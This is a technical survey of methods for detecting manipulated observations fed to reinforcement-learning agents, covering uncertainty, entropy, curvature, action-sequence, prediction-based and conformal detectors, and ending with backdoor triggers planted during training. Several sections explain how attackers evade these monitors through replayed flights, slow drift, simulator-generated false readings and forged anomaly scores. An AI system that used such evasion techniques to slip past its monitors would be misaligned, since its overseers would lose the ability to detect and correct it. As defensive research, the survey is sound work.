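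Ensembles aren't always the best detectors. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of two simple control tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993 when the pole was four times its usual length and 0.833 when gravity was ten times as strong. In Pendulum, where the agent swings a hanging pole upright, the ensemble's best result was 0.619, against 0.727 for dropout. All of these figures except 0.833 are a method's best result across many altered versions of the task, so typical performance was lower. Dropout also gave a false alarm on the unaltered pendulum, where its score rose above the alarm threshold mid-episode.

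Sedlmeier and colleagues justify their score with an older result, that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data near an input. If that holds, the variance of the ten heads measures much the same thing as the kernel density estimate and would also miss replayed observations. The heads also share hidden layers, so a perturbation that produces familiar activations there can make all ten agree on the wrong value. Some designers instead use an ensemble to predict the next observation rather than the value, and *PolicyGuard* uses an uncertainty estimate against planted triggers.

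### How evenly the policy spreads its probability

Many agents have no reward estimate for each action. Their networks output action probabilities directly, and the agent draws its action from them. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, proposed a detector for such agents called PEOC. Its score is the entropy of the probabilities:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x)\ln\pi(a\mid x)$$

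If the lander's policy gives one of its four actions a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.03 + 3 × 0.046 ≈ 0.17 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). If all four have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, the maximum. A policy that performs well usually doesn't act randomly, so training should lower the entropy on the observations it covers. High entropy would then suggest that an observation is unfamiliar.

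Entropy doesn't depend on which action has the high probability. Suppose the policy gives "fire the main engine" 0.97 at the true height, and a false height shifts the 0.97 to "do nothing". The entropy is 0.17 nats both times, although the lander is now falling. If the policy was undecided at the true height, the attack even lowers the entropy, so the manipulated observation looks safer than the real one. An attacker can cause this deliberately, because a widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner has a setting for how confident the network should be in its wrong answer.

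High entropy can also be harmless. When two actions are equally good, a well-trained policy may split its probability between them, which raises the score on a clean observation. In many robot controllers trained with PPO, the policy is a Gaussian whose width doesn't depend on the observation, so the entropy is constant and useless as a score.

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested PEOC on CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. They trained 40 policies on four levels each and kept the eight that reached the maximum reward. They then measured how well the detectors separated screens of the four training levels from screens of new ones. With the fully trained policies, PEOC's AUROC had a median of 0.63 and was 0.52 in the worst of the eight runs, hardly better than guessing. An autoencoder reached a median of 0.65.

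PEOC did better, with a median of 0.74, when it used a copy of the policy saved after the first training update. This result fits poorly with the theory, because a policy that has barely started training has had little chance to become confident on familiar observations. Sedlmeier and colleagues suspect that the early network contains general features of the screen, and that later training replaces them with features that matter for the score. A system that used this version would run an almost untrained network alongside the acting one. The untrained network's entropy might reveal an unfamiliar screen, but it would no longer indicate how the acting network had responded.

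The test also involved no attacker. Müller and colleagues, some of whom had worked on UBOOD and PEOC, later criticised the field for using scenarios so simple that they reduce to ordinary pattern recognition. That criticism arguably applies to this test, which involved telling four known game levels from new ones.

### The shape of the loss around an observation

Entropy describes the policy's output at one observation. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) examines how that output changes when the observation changes slightly. Its test can therefore flag an observation even if the policy's entropy is low.

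Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest probability at the received observation $x$. The loss at a nearby point $z$ is $J(z)=-\ln\pi(a^*\mid z)$, which is 0 if the policy is certain of $a^*$ and grows as $a^*$ becomes less likely. The detector takes a small step $\eta$ in a direction that raises the loss, and compares the new loss with what a straight line would predict:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(x))}{\lVert\nabla J(x)\rVert_2},\qquad L(x)=J(x+\eta)-\big[J(x)+\nabla J(x)\cdot\eta\big]$$

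Here $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\nabla J$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each reading. For a small step, $L(x)$ is about $\tfrac12\eta^{\top}H\eta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The score therefore measures curvature, and it is negative when the loss bends below the straight line.

For example, suppose the loss is 0.05 and the slope predicts a rise to 0.08. The loss might reach only 0.06 at a clean observation, for a score of −0.02, and 0.079 at a manipulated one, for a score of −0.001. If clean scores average −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the second score is 4.75 standard deviations from the average and sets off the alarm.

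The reason for the difference lies in how attackers find perturbations. They search near the true observation for a point where a wrong action has a low loss $J_\tau$, and pay a penalty $D$ for moving too far away. If the search ends at a local minimum of $J_\tau+D$, the sum cannot bend downwards in any direction there. Any downward bend in $J_\tau$ must therefore be no stronger than the upward bend in $D$:

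$$\lambda_{\min}\!\left(\nabla^2J_\tau\right)\ge -c$$

In this inequality, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the most negative curvature in any direction, and $c$ is the largest curvature of the penalty. Once the attack has succeeded, the wrong action has the highest probability, so $J_\tau$ is the same loss that the detector measures. Clean observations have no such limit, because training adjusts the network's weights, not the observations.

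For Atari screens, $H$ is as large as the covariance matrix that MDX avoids, so computing it in full would be far too slow. The test uses only one gradient and two policy evaluations per observation, but it needs access to the network's gradients.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tried six attacks on agents for seven Atari games. They set the threshold so that 1% of clean observations would cause a false alarm. They also tested a simpler detector, which adds random noise to the observation and measures how much the loss changes. The table gives the share of manipulated observations that each detector caught, from the worst game to the best.

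| Attack | Curvature test | Random-noise test |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step along the gradient) | 0.994–1.000 | 0.413–0.990 |
| FGSM repeated with momentum | 0.910–1.000 | 0.470–0.991 |
| FGSM with Nesterov momentum | 0.865–1.000 | 0.574–0.997 |
| DeepFool | 0.860–0.996 | 0.268–0.936 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.713–0.988 | 0.119–0.785 |
| Elastic net | 0.687–0.943 | 0.212–0.743 |

The two hardest attacks to detect, Carlini and Wagner's and the elastic net, look for the smallest change to an observation that makes the agent choose a wrong action. In every game, the curvature test still caught at least two thirds of the manipulated observations, though it catches fewer when the attacker also optimises against the test's score.

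The proof of the inequality applies only to attacks that reach a local minimum. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks often don't, and rely on their experiments to show that the scores rise anyway. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover false observations that did not come from a local search, such as replayed game screens.

### Which action follows which

An attacker can also prepare one fixed pattern in advance and add it to every screen. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues computed such patterns, called universal perturbations, for three Atari games in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021). Adding the pattern takes about 0.027 milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with the game. Changing each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range made an ordinary Pong agent lose every game.

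A detector called AD³ uses only the agent's actions. In normal play, the current action is a good predictor of the next one. A Pong agent moving its paddle up will probably keep moving it up for a few steps. False observations tend to disrupt these patterns, whatever the perturbation looks like.

AD³ first counts how often each action follows each other action in 12 clean episodes. This gives the probabilities $q(b\mid a)$ of action $b$ after action $a$. During a new episode it keeps a running estimate $p(b\mid a)$ of the same probabilities and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one preceding action can be written as

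$$D(a)=\sum_b p(b\mid a)\,\ln\frac{p(b\mid a)}{q(b\mid a)}$$

Suppose that in clean play "up" follows "up" 90% of the time and "down" follows it 10% of the time. An episode with rates of 85% and 15% has a divergence of 0.012, while one with rates of 50% and 50% has a divergence of 0.51.

AD³ sets its threshold using another 24 clean episodes, and for Pong it was the highest divergence in them. The estimate is unstable early in an episode because it is based on few actions, so AD³ ignores the first 400 steps of Pong. After that, it raises an alarm if the divergence is above the threshold for at least 90% of a 200-step window. The earliest possible alarm is therefore about 600 steps into the game, or 40 seconds at normal playing speed.

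Tekgul and colleagues tested AD³ against five attacks. Four reuse a single perturbation, and the fifth, FGSM, computes a new one at every step. They trained agents for each game with DQN, A2C and PPO. Precision is the share of alarms that came from attacked episodes, and recall is the share of attacked episodes that set off an alarm. Ranges show the worst and best results across the attacks.

| Game | DQN: precision / recall | A2C: precision / recall | PPO: precision / recall |
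|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway | 1.0 / 0.8–1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.5–1.0 |
| Breakout | 0.2–0.7 / 0.2–1.0 | 1.0 / 0.8–1.0 | 0.8–1.0 / 1.0 |

For Breakout with PPO, the figures cover four of the five attacks. Each result comes from ten episodes, so a recall of 0.8 means two missed attacks. The team chose the settings for each agent by searching for the best F1 score, which requires examples of attacks. An operator with only clean recordings could not tune the detector this way and should expect worse results.

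In Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a road, AD³ missed attacks that changed few actions, in some episodes only 20% to 30% of them. For the PPO agent, these misses did little damage because the reward stayed high. In Breakout, an attacked agent can lose the game in as few as 112 steps, before the running estimate has settled, so AD³ needed a shorter waiting period of 60 steps. Clean episodes also have a high divergence at that point, which explains the false alarms.

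An alarm can be useful even if nothing repairs the observations. Agents trained with the robustness method of Zhang and colleagues won every game of Pong against perturbations of 1%, but lost at least nine in ten against perturbations of 2%. With AD³ the agent lost none, because Tekgul and colleagues stopped each game at the alarm and did not count it as a loss. Stopping at the alarm suits Pong better than it suits a lander, which cannot safely stop in mid-air.

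AD³ needs no access to the network, but it works only with discrete actions and sustained attacks. A few false readings at a critical moment barely change the action counts, and Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that a knowledgeable attacker could attack less often. Wu and colleagues still list modelling action sequences among the main detection methods in their 2025 survey.

### From an alarm to a cause

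An operator can't tell from high entropy or an unusual action sequence which part of the system has failed. Diagnosis tries to identify the faults that would explain the record. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, define this problem for agents that follow a learned policy. They start with a function that rates from 0 to 1 how consistent a series of observations is with the policy and a simulator of the environment. A rating at or below a chosen threshold calls for a diagnosis, which is an explanation that fits the observations.

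Their work concerns faulty actions, such as a motor that does not respond. How much the diagnosis can reveal depends on what the operator knows about possible faults. A weak fault model describes only how the system behaves when it works, while a strong fault model also lists specific ways it can fail.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions* (2024), works through an example with MountainCar, where a car in a valley must build up speed to climb the right-hand hill. The car can accelerate left (L), do nothing (N) or accelerate right (R). In normal operation it would take the ten actions R, R, R, N, N, L, L, L, R, R. Suppose the operator sees the car's state only at the start and after steps 5, 7 and 10.

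With a weak fault model, the program simulates the normal run and compares it with the record. The two match after step 5 and differ after step 7, so the first failure must have occurred at step 6 or 7. With a strong fault model, the operator supplies three candidates: L does nothing, R does nothing, or L accelerates right. The program simulates all three, and only the first fits the record. If R did nothing, the car would already be in the wrong place after step 5, and if L accelerated right, it would be in the wrong place after step 7.

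Natan and colleagues proved that the second program keeps exactly the candidates that fit all the observations. The proof and the 2024 experiments assume a deterministic environment and policy, an accurate simulator, and a fault that is present whenever the agent takes the affected action. The experiments measured running time, which grew in proportion to the number of candidates. If a fault can come and go, each action may or may not have failed, so ten actions allow 1,024 combinations. The 2026 paper describes these harder cases and provides recorded faults in seven standard environments for testing future methods, but offers no solution.

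For manipulated observations, the most important assumption is that the record is true. If an attacker falsifies the reading after step 7, the weak-model program reports a failed action at step 6 or 7, although every action worked. The strong-model program stops as soon as one candidate remains, so a false reading that rules out the other two candidates produces a wrong diagnosis. An operator could add sensor faults to the list, such as a height reading that is always 0.3 too high, but an attacker can choose an unlisted manipulation or one that imitates a broken motor.

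### Does a misled network show signs of it?

The curvature test provides the best evidence that an agent's own network can reveal manipulated observations. Across seven games and six ways of computing a perturbation, most manipulated observations left a measurable trace in the network, even when the attacker tried to keep the change as small as possible. The other results offer less support. Entropy barely separated familiar from unfamiliar screens when Sedlmeier and colleagues used the fully trained policy, and the tests of value uncertainty used altered environments, not deliberate attacks.

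Replay shows why the assumption cannot hold in general. If an attacker feeds the agent the readings from an earlier clean landing, the value estimates, entropy and curvature are the same as in that landing. If the policy is deterministic and uses only the current readings, it also repeats the earlier actions, so AD³ detects nothing unusual. The network is working correctly, but it is computing actions for the earlier flight.

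Where the signals do change, they still come from the network under attack. An attacker with a copy of that network can calculate how a perturbation will affect the entropy or the value estimates, as well as the action. The attacker may then find an observation that produces the wrong action while keeping the signal normal.

Internal warning signs are less reliable if the attacker controls more than the observations. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies teams in which compromised members can replace their planned actions just before carrying them out. If a single agent were compromised this way, its policy network would still receive true readings and compute sensible actions, so its internal signals would stay normal at first while the machine did something else. The signals might change later, once the machine reached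 unfamiliar situations. An intruder who can rewrite the agent's software could also make it report a falsely low anomaly score at any time.

Moving the detector outside the agent reduces this risk. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a multi-agent framework that averages the activations of normally behaving agents and flags any agent whose activations are too far from it. *BARD-MARL* (2026) gives an outside detector the recorded observations, actions and rewards of simulated traffic-light controllers. A separate computer that receives the activations directly would make it harder to get a forged score accepted, but it would not help against replay.

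## Checking observations against a prediction of what should come next

A false observation that looks ordinary by itself may still be impossible given the one before it. To catch this, a detector can predict the next observation from the last observation and usually the last action, then score the difference between the prediction and the observation that arrives. Most of these detectors work from the record of observations and actions, without access to the policy network. They also need an accurate model of how the environment behaves, which usually means training a second network on clean data.

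### Predicting the next game screen

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) used an early version of this method to protect agents that play Atari games, in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*. They trained a network on a million screens per game to predict the current screen from the last few screens and the actions taken in between. The agent chose a random action 30% of the time during recording, so the data also covered moves that the policy would seldom make.

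The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.3% of the brightness range, which is less than one grey level. A predicted screen may easily be further off than that, so comparing pixels would reveal little. The detector therefore runs the policy on both the predicted screen $\hat x_t$ and the received screen $x_t$, and compares the action probabilities:

$$D=\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid\hat x_t)-\pi(a\mid x_t)\big|$$

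Suppose a Pong agent assigns "up", "stay" and "down" probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on the predicted screen, and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 on the received one. The score is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.75 = 1.60, out of a maximum of 2. If the probabilities on the received screen are instead 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, the score is 0.04. A false screen that leaves the action probabilities unchanged also gets a low score, but it does no immediate harm.

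The predictor takes earlier screens as its input, and those may be false too. Lin and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the attacker computes the perturbations to mislead the policy, and they hardly affect a different network such as the predictor. In three games, they attacked 200 screens in a row, and the detection score stayed high during the attacks and low between them.

In 2017, the team tested the detector on five games (Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man) against three attacks that tampered with half of all screens. Its precision and recall were generally better than those of three detectors that examine one screen at a time. One of the three was an autoencoder with the same architecture and amount of training data as the team's detector, but without the action input. This comparison is the most informative because it suggests that the improvement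 came from using information over time, not from a larger network.

After an alarm, the agent can act on the predicted screen instead of the observed one. In the experiments, agents that did this kept much of their reward even when the attacker tampered with a large share of the screens, while agents that chose a random action after each alarm did much worse. The predicted screen contains nothing from the current false one, but it is based on earlier screens, which must be nearly correct. If an attacker replaced whole screens, the predictor would start from a false situation and the agent would act on a prediction of what follows from it.

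More accurate predictors also gave better detection when the team compared predictors from different stages of training on Pong. The team expected the method to suit games and controlled indoor robotics, and considered open outdoor settings much harder. Their attackers did not know about the detector.

### PEDM: a thousand candidates for the next observation

A single prediction doesn't show how large a mismatch is normal. If gusts often change the lander's speed by 0.05, a mismatch of 0.05 means little, but the same mismatch in still air may be a sign of tampering. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) addressed this with a detector called PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*.

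PEDM has five networks. Each takes the current observation and action and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every reading in the next observation. If the reading turns out to be $s'$, the training loss for it is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2+\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalises a wide distribution, and the second penalises an error that is large relative to the predicted width. For an error of 0.02, the loss is −2.61 with $\sigma=0.01$, −3.41 with $\sigma=0.02$ and −2.28 with $\sigma=0.1$. The loss is lowest when the predicted width matches the network's typical error, so the network learns how random the environment is. Each network starts from different random weights, as in the value ensembles, and also trains on its own random resample of the data. The team used 45 clean episodes for training and another five for choosing the alarm threshold.

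At each step, PEDM draws 200 samples from each network's predicted distribution, which gives 1,000 candidates for the next observation. It calculates the mean squared difference between each candidate and the observation that arrives, averaged over all readings, and uses the smallest result as the anomaly score.

Here is the calculation for one made-up step of the lander, using two readings and one candidate per network. The craft is at height 0.500 and falling with its engines off. The true next observation is a height of 0.480 and a vertical speed of −0.43, but an attacker may add 0.3 to the height. The last two columns give the errors in millionths.

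| Candidate | Height | Vertical speed | Error if 0.480 arrives | Error if 0.780 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | −0.43 | 0.5 | 44,701 |
| 2 | 0.479 | −0.42 | 50.5 | 45,351 |
| 3 | 0.480 | −0.44 | 50 | 45,050 |
| 4 | 0.482 | −0.43 | 2 | 44,402 |
| 5 | 0.478 | −0.43 | 2 | 45,602 |

For candidate 1 and the true observation, the error is (0.001² + 0²)/2, or 0.5 millionths. This is the smallest error in its column, so it is the score. With the false height, the smallest error is 44,402 millionths, almost 90,000 times as large.

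Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and largest error, but the smallest error worked best in all their tests. If a gust can push the craft either left or right, half of the candidates will be wrong whichever way it goes, and an average would treat both outcomes as suspicious. With the smallest error, one good candidate is enough. The drawback is that, with enough samples, some candidate will lie close to almost any observation. The team did not encounter this problem with 200 samples per network.

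PEDM was tested on four simulated control tasks, with disturbances that made the body heavier, pushed it with an outside force or altered the actions. The table gives the AUROC for severe disturbances. The nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to the most similar clean data. The last column gives results when the score is the spread of PEDM's candidates, without comparing them to the observation that arrives.

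| Task | PEDM | Gaussian, observation only | Nearest neighbours, observation only | Nearest neighbours, whole transition | Spread of PEDM's candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Pusher | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Reacher | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The benefit of prediction is clearest in CartPole. The policy corrected for the disturbance well enough to keep the pole upright, so the observations stayed in the familiar range. But the cart still responded to each action differently than predicted, and PEDM detected this. The last column shows that uncertainty alone works poorly compared with checking the outcome. Haider and colleagues suspect that the five networks often confidently make the same wrong prediction in abnormal situations, which would keep the spread of their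 predictions small.

A second set of tests used false observations, which the earlier disturbances did not involve. In these seven tasks, the policy also received the altered readings. PEDM's AUROC was at least 0.99 against random noise, at least 0.87 when some sensors showed only zero, and at least 0.89 when some readings were multiplied by a constant. Against a slowly growing error, its AUROC ranged from 1.00 in one task to 0.57 in CartPole.

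### Jumps between familiar places

Majadas, García and Fernández give a small example of tampering that only a transition can reveal, in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (2024). An agent moves through a three-by-three grid. When it moves up from the bottom row to the middle, the attacker reports a square in the top row. The agent has visited that square many times, so a detector that judges each observation by itself does not flag it. But no single move leads from the bottom row to the top, so a detector that examines the whole transition flags it immediately.

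Their detector compares new transitions with clean ones instead of predicting anything. It writes each clean transition (observation, action, next observation and reward) as one list of numbers and groups the lists with the k-means algorithm, which places a chosen number of centres so that the data lie close to them. A new transition sets off an alarm if it is farther from the nearest centre than the average distance in that group.

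Majadas and colleagues tested the detector with 1,024 groups and about 25,000 clean transitions per task, against five attacks, some of which struck only at moments chosen to do the most damage. The reported accuracy at detecting attacks was 0.84 to 1.00 on a larger grid, 0.83 to 1.00 in Acrobot (where the agent swings up a two-part arm), 0.69 to 0.86 in CartPole, and 0.61 to 0.80 in MountainCar. These figures are a poor guide to daily use because an average is a very low threshold. If clean distances are spread evenly around it, about half of all clean transitions will set off an alarm. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

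The detector's distance formula may contribute to the weak result in MountainCar because it adds up squared differences without rescaling the readings. The car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so a reading that is 0.025 too high is off by over a third of the top speed. That error still adds far less to the sum than a different action, which adds at least 1. Small, smooth changes of this sort were enough to mislead the agent. The detector also needs the reward at each step, which may be unavailable after deployment.

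Larger tests confirm that checking transitions is useful. When Mittag and colleagues shuffled some of the lander's readings in time, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.93 for PEDM. Shuffling keeps the values of each affected reading within their usual range but changes their order.

But a jump raises PEDM's score only at the step where it happens. Suppose the attacker keeps adding 0.3 to the lander's height. At the next step, PEDM starts from the false height of 0.780, predicts about 0.759, and receives something close to that. The score returns to normal because gravity and engine thrust work the same way at both heights. The readings then look fine until the legs touch the ground at a reported height of 0.3, so an operator who dismisses the first alarm as a glitch may not get another one in time.

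### Looking further ahead

An attacker can also avoid the first jump by introducing the error gradually. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) tries to catch slow changes by predicting more than one step ahead. If a height reading gains 0.001 of extra error per step, a one-step prediction is off by only 0.001, but a 20-step prediction is off by 0.020, which may be large enough to stand out.

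The predictor is a recurrent network that doesn't receive the actions. For each reading, it generates samples of the next value without assuming that the values follow a Gaussian distribution. To predict further ahead, it treats its own sample as the next observation and repeats the process. Five such networks draw eight samples each, and the anomaly score is the average distance between these 40 samples and the observation the agent receives.

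Danesh and Fern trained the predictor on 10,000 clean episodes for each of seven tasks. They introduced eight kinds of changes at random moments, four to the sensors and four to the environment. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead clearly improved detection of sensor drift. For sudden changes, predicting one step ahead was usually best. The longer predictions did much worse when sensors dropped to zero. Predicting 20 steps ahead also means waiting 20 steps for the comparison, and the predictor's errors build up over those steps.

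The network's memory of earlier observations also helped. Without it, the AUROC for one-step predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.78 in Acrobot and from 0.87 to 0.80 in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. A single observation may not be enough to predict the next one, and earlier observations can narrow the possibilities.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. On the lander, its average AUROC for the four sensor changes is 1.00 at one step, although drift reportedly scored clearly worse than the others at that distance. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the published results. In their tests of severe disturbances, the recurrent predictor scored between 0.42 and 0.67, while PEDM scored between 0.85 and 0.96. In the original experiments, around 10% of clean steps also triggered false alarms, a rate Danesh and Fern considered much too high for practical use.

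### Noise with a pattern in time

A false signal can have the usual size at every step and still follow an unusual pattern. Nasvytis and colleagues generated such signals with the formula

$$Y_t=\phi Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $Y_t$ is the noise on a reading at step $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random value, and $\phi$ sets how much of the previous noise carries over. If $\phi$ is 0, the noise is uncorrelated and each error is independent of the last. If $\phi$ is 0.95, an error of 0.100 leads on average to an error of 0.095 at the next step, as with the smudged camera lens. In a second version, the noise depends on its value two steps earlier.

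The agents in these tests had trained with uncorrelated noise on their observations. Partway through an episode, the researchers switched to correlated noise of the same size. In the simplest test, the true state never changed and the agent received only noise. The best prediction for uncorrelated noise is its average, with the usual spread. Correlated noise has the same average and spread, so each prediction error looks normal. PEDM's AUROC was therefore near chance, at 0.51 and 0.50 for the two versions.

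Correlation between errors shows only over several steps. Uncorrelated errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, so ten in a row have the same sign only about once in 512 cases, but with strongly correlated noise this happens often. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, therefore examines the last ten observations together. For each reading it computes a large set of statistics, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between neighbouring values.

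DEXTER then passes the statistics for each reading to an isolation forest, a method that cuts the data at random places until every point is separated from the others. Unusual points tend to need fewer cuts. With the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, for example, the first random cut between 1 and 50 has a 94% chance of falling between 4 and 50, which isolates the 50. The forest repeats this with many sets of random cuts and converts the average number of cuts into a score for the reading. The final anomaly score is the average of these scores over all readings.

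On the series of pure noise, DEXTER reached 0.89 and 0.83. In three control tasks with correlated noise on the observations, it averaged 0.83, compared with 0.59 for PEDM, and scored higher in 17 of 18 settings. Its lowest scores in these tasks were 0.60 to 0.63, in Reacher, a simulated robot arm, with noise that depended on its own value two steps earlier.

Nasvytis and colleagues also repeated Haider's tests with mechanical disturbances in CartPole and Reacher. PEDM did better in nearly all the severe cases, as expected of a method that can react after a single step. DEXTER did better in most of the minor ones, but in nine of ten comparisons it unexpectedly scored higher for a minor disturbance than for a severe one of the same kind. The tests compared late steps with early steps of the same episode, which can distort the scores. However, Mittag and colleagues found no such distortion for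 DEXTER in their own environments, so the unexpected result remains unexplained.

DEXTER has other weaknesses. Each of its forests examines only one reading, so it can miss a contradiction between two, such as a height that rises while the vertical speed points down. It also ignores the agent's actions, and it is slow. Mittag and colleagues measured it at 4 to 117 milliseconds per step, while PEDM typically took about 0.2. *DEEDEE* (2025) introduced a detector that needs much less computation and also works without a trained model of the environment, and reported matching or exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods on standard tests.

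### What a conformal guarantee covers

All of these detectors need a threshold, and none comes with a guarantee about how many manipulations it will catch. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* provides such a guarantee for its detector, which consists of five conditional variational autoencoders. These reconstruct the next observation, using the current one as an additional input. The reconstruction should be accurate if the next observation often followed the current one in training. The action is not an input, because the policy always takes the same action in response to the same observation.

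To choose the threshold, the designers record the reconstruction errors of all five networks on clean steps and sort them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error a chosen fraction $\delta$ of the way through the list. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition reach the threshold. The paper states that this guarantees detecting a fraction $1-\delta$ of abnormal transitions.

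With $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 clean steps, the five networks produce 5,000 errors, and the threshold is the 250th smallest. About 95% of clean errors are therefore above it. Because the calibration uses only clean data, this result holds only for clean steps, and for a new one only if it is interchangeable with the recorded ones. Applying the result to abnormal transitions requires assuming that their errors are at least as large as clean errors. Even then, the figure for the whole detector is lower, because each network may miss the threshold 5% of the time, so all five might reach it in as few as 75% of cases.

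The same calculation applies to clean steps, so at this setting the detector would flag 75% to 95% of them. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate, and they use five networks partly to reduce false alarms. A threshold at the 95th percentile, as in the conformal version of MDX, would be more practical. With a single network, it would limit false alarms to about 5% of interchangeable clean steps, but it would not guarantee any limit on missed attacks.

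An attacker can break the assumption about large errors by supplying a false observation that matches what the networks predict. All five networks then reconstruct it well, and the detector raises no alarm. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover all manipulations.

The experiments didn't test the guarantee either, since AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. They used 2,000 episodes in each of four tasks, half unaltered and the rest with changed physics or randomly disturbed actions. No episode had false observations. On the lander, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.71 for changed physics and 0.81 for disturbed actions, against 0.63 and 0.66 for PEDM. The detector had the best overall score in every task, but DEXTER was better at detecting disturbed actions in three of the four.

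### Manipulations that fit the prediction

Slow drift remains a problem for all these methods. In the lander example, if the attacker adds only 0.001 to the height, the agent receives 0.481 instead of 0.480. Candidate 1 then matches exactly, and PEDM's score is 0, lower than for the true observation. If the error grows by another 0.001 at every step, it reaches 0.3 after 300 steps. The same error had a score of 44,402 when it was introduced all at once.

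The length of an episode limits how slowly the attacker can introduce an error. To build up an error of 0.3 during a flight of 300 steps, the attacker must add an average of at least 0.001 per step, and a prediction far enough ahead may reveal this drift. A power plant that runs for months imposes no such limit. The detector could also compare the reported height with the sum of the reported speeds, since the two would slowly diverge, but an attacker who controls both readings can adjust the speed to match.

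Haider and colleagues consider it tolerable to miss disturbances that don't affect the agent's performance. Drift mostly had little effect in their tests. In CartPole, for example, it lowered the reward only from 500 to 468. But that drift was not designed to do damage, whereas an attacker who wants a lander to fire its engine too late can choose which reading drifts and in which direction.

Randomness in the environment lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected. If gusts change the lander's speed by about 0.1 at each step, PEDM learns a wide distribution, and a false change of 0.1 will be close to one of its candidates. Wind that the agent cannot observe has this effect because the predictor cannot distinguish it from chance. Prashant and colleagues instead count highly random transitions as abnormal, so their detector is likely to raise false alarms in windy but otherwise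 normal flights. A Gaussian can also assign high probability to outcomes that never occur. For example, if a ball always bounces one unit to the left or right, a Gaussian fitted to both outcomes peaks in the middle.

A prediction can also be accurate in a situation the policy has never encountered. A lander that someone has moved far off to the side still falls at the usual rate, so each step fits the model. Mittag and colleagues therefore added a distance score to a transition detector to flag unfamiliar combinations of state and action, but on average this didn't improve detection.

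Delayed readings on the lander are partly detectable because they show the effect of each engine burn too late. Detectors that check single observations scored about 0.50 against delay, and a simple one-step predictor scored 0.69. The mismatch appears only around changes of action. If the engines stay off for longer than the delay, the late readings follow one another as the model predicts.

An attacker can remove even that clue by replaying a whole earlier flight that starts close to the lander's current position, so there is no noticeable jump. A deterministic policy that uses only the current reading repeats the recorded actions, so every transition has the same prediction error as it did originally. A policy that chooses some actions at random is harder to deceive this way, because its actions soon differ from the recorded ones and the replayed craft does not respond to them.

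An attacker with a good simulator can evade this check too. The simulator starts from a false height slightly different from the true one, then uses each action the agent chooses to compute the next false observation from the last. The simulated craft slows when the engine fires and falls when the engine stops, while the real one may be about to hit the ground. If the simulator is exact and the false flight looks like an ordinary one, no detector that relies only on the agent's record can distinguish the false flight from a real one.

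## Detecting triggers planted during training

An attacker who can tamper with a policy's training can plant a backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training observations and gives a high reward when the agent responds to the pattern with a harmful action. The trained policy behaves well until the trigger appears. Once the agent is running, the attacker needs neither a simulator nor a carefully computed perturbation.

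The trigger can be tiny because the network has already learned how to respond to it. In *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, or 0.13% of a typical Atari screen, reduced a Breakout agent's average score from 445 to 33. The attacker may not need access to the sensors. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives the example of a car whose policy ignores stop signs when a certain sticker is nearby. The camera records the sticker correctly, so nobody has falsified the observation.

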